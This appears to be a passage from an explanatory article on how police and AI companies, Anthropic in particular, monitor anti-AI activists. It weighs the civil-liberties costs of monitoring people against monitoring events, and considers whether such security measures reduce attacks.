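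The same officials wrote that opposition might include vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity". Their list grouped crimes with free speech and peaceful assembly, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer, told the Inquirer that police were demonising community opposition. A police spokesman replied that such assessments keep officers informed and do not label lawful speech as criminal.

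Police have good reason to investigate a post about taking explosives to a data centre, but they can do so without a category that also covers peaceful local opponents. Boguslaw fears the category could include an elderly resident who opposes a data centre at a council meeting. He and Hedges are openly hostile to this kind of policing, and the passages quoted from the reports do not show that officers have applied the category to anyone like that. But people who know that police may be reading their posts could stay silent even if no officer contacts them.

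### A company that watches its critics

Boguslaw reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and predict incidents, which he called a "pre-crime" approach. The company did not answer his request for comment, but its job advertisements and earlier statements contain part of its account.

Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes a job tracking threats that include terrorism, crime, insiders, foreign states and "activism". A separate team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger the company's staff. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* lists reputation, along with people, assets and operations, among the things the company's security team protects. Reputation is a poor reason to monitor people, since a peaceful protest can damage it without endangering anyone.

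Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to track concerning behaviour and notice escalation early. The newspaper found that the company was already tracking several people involved in incidents it reported to police. This is some evidence that the process identifies the right people, though the company may be more likely to report someone it is already watching. If the list is long, nearly everyone on it may still be harmless.

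Monitoring events is easier to justify than monitoring people. An Anthropic security manager said that a contractor, Samdesk, gave the company about an hour's notice that organisers had brought forward a protest near an executive's meetings. Staff planned another route and took the executive in through a hotel's service entrance. They needed to know the time and place of a public event, but not who was attending.

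A man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic alerted the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing its internal policy. Police did not arrest the man, who later said he had been joking. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* places Anthropic's report to police in 2025, while Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime »* places the conversation on 14 August, apparently in 2026, and the report five days later.

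It was reasonable for Anthropic to report an apparent threat to kill someone, though five days would be a long delay if the company thought the threat was serious. Withholding the messages protected the user's privacy but left police unable to judge the threat for themselves. Anthropic was the possible victim and also held the evidence. It could have given police the threatening messages and kept the rest of the user's conversations private.

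Eric Goldman, a law professor, pointed out that AI companies may face serious liability if they fail to report a threat and a crime follows. He expects that as the public grows more hostile to these companies, they will face more pressure to report people whom the police should not be targeting. Reporting a harmless user usually has no consequences for the company, but it may lead to a police visit for the user.

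Early warning can help because some attackers talk before they act. According to Lubrano, Moreno-Gama had called for violence against technology chief executives before the attack on Altman's home. Police or a company could act on such a remark without collecting the opinions of everyone who dislikes AI. They could open a file on a person only after a threat, a named target or a sign of preparation, and delete it after a fixed period if nothing followed. An outside reviewer could check whether staff followed these rules. Neither this approach nor reading every critic's posts would catch an attacker who said nothing.

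### Does any of this reduce attacks?

There is little direct evidence that any of these measures reduces the number of attacks. Mitch and colleagues found that enforcement systems with weak rules, leadership, checks or penalties had more frequent gaps in security. This finding concerns whether companies adopt safeguards and does not show how many attackers the safeguards stop.

Protection has interrupted some attacks. Security checks caught a letter bomb at a Mexican university, and Swiss police stopped would-be attackers driving to IBM's site. People deterred by security or punishment are much harder to count because they usually leave no record. Attackers may also choose an easier target, so a company that counts only attacks on its own buildings could believe it had prevented attacks that had moved elsewhere.

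Attacks are also too rare for anyone to tell quickly whether a new security measure works. Suppose a country suffers an average of two serious attacks a year, and a measure cuts the average to one. The chance of a year without any attack would rise from about 14% to about 37%. A single quiet year would therefore be weak evidence that the measure worked, and being sure might take many years of records from many companies.

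Smaller questions are easier to answer, such as whether a training course makes it harder for intruders to follow staff through a company's doors. Testers could try to do this, as the man at Anthropic did, 100 times before the course and 100 times after it. If they got in 60 times before and 20 times after, the company would know that it had made that route harder.
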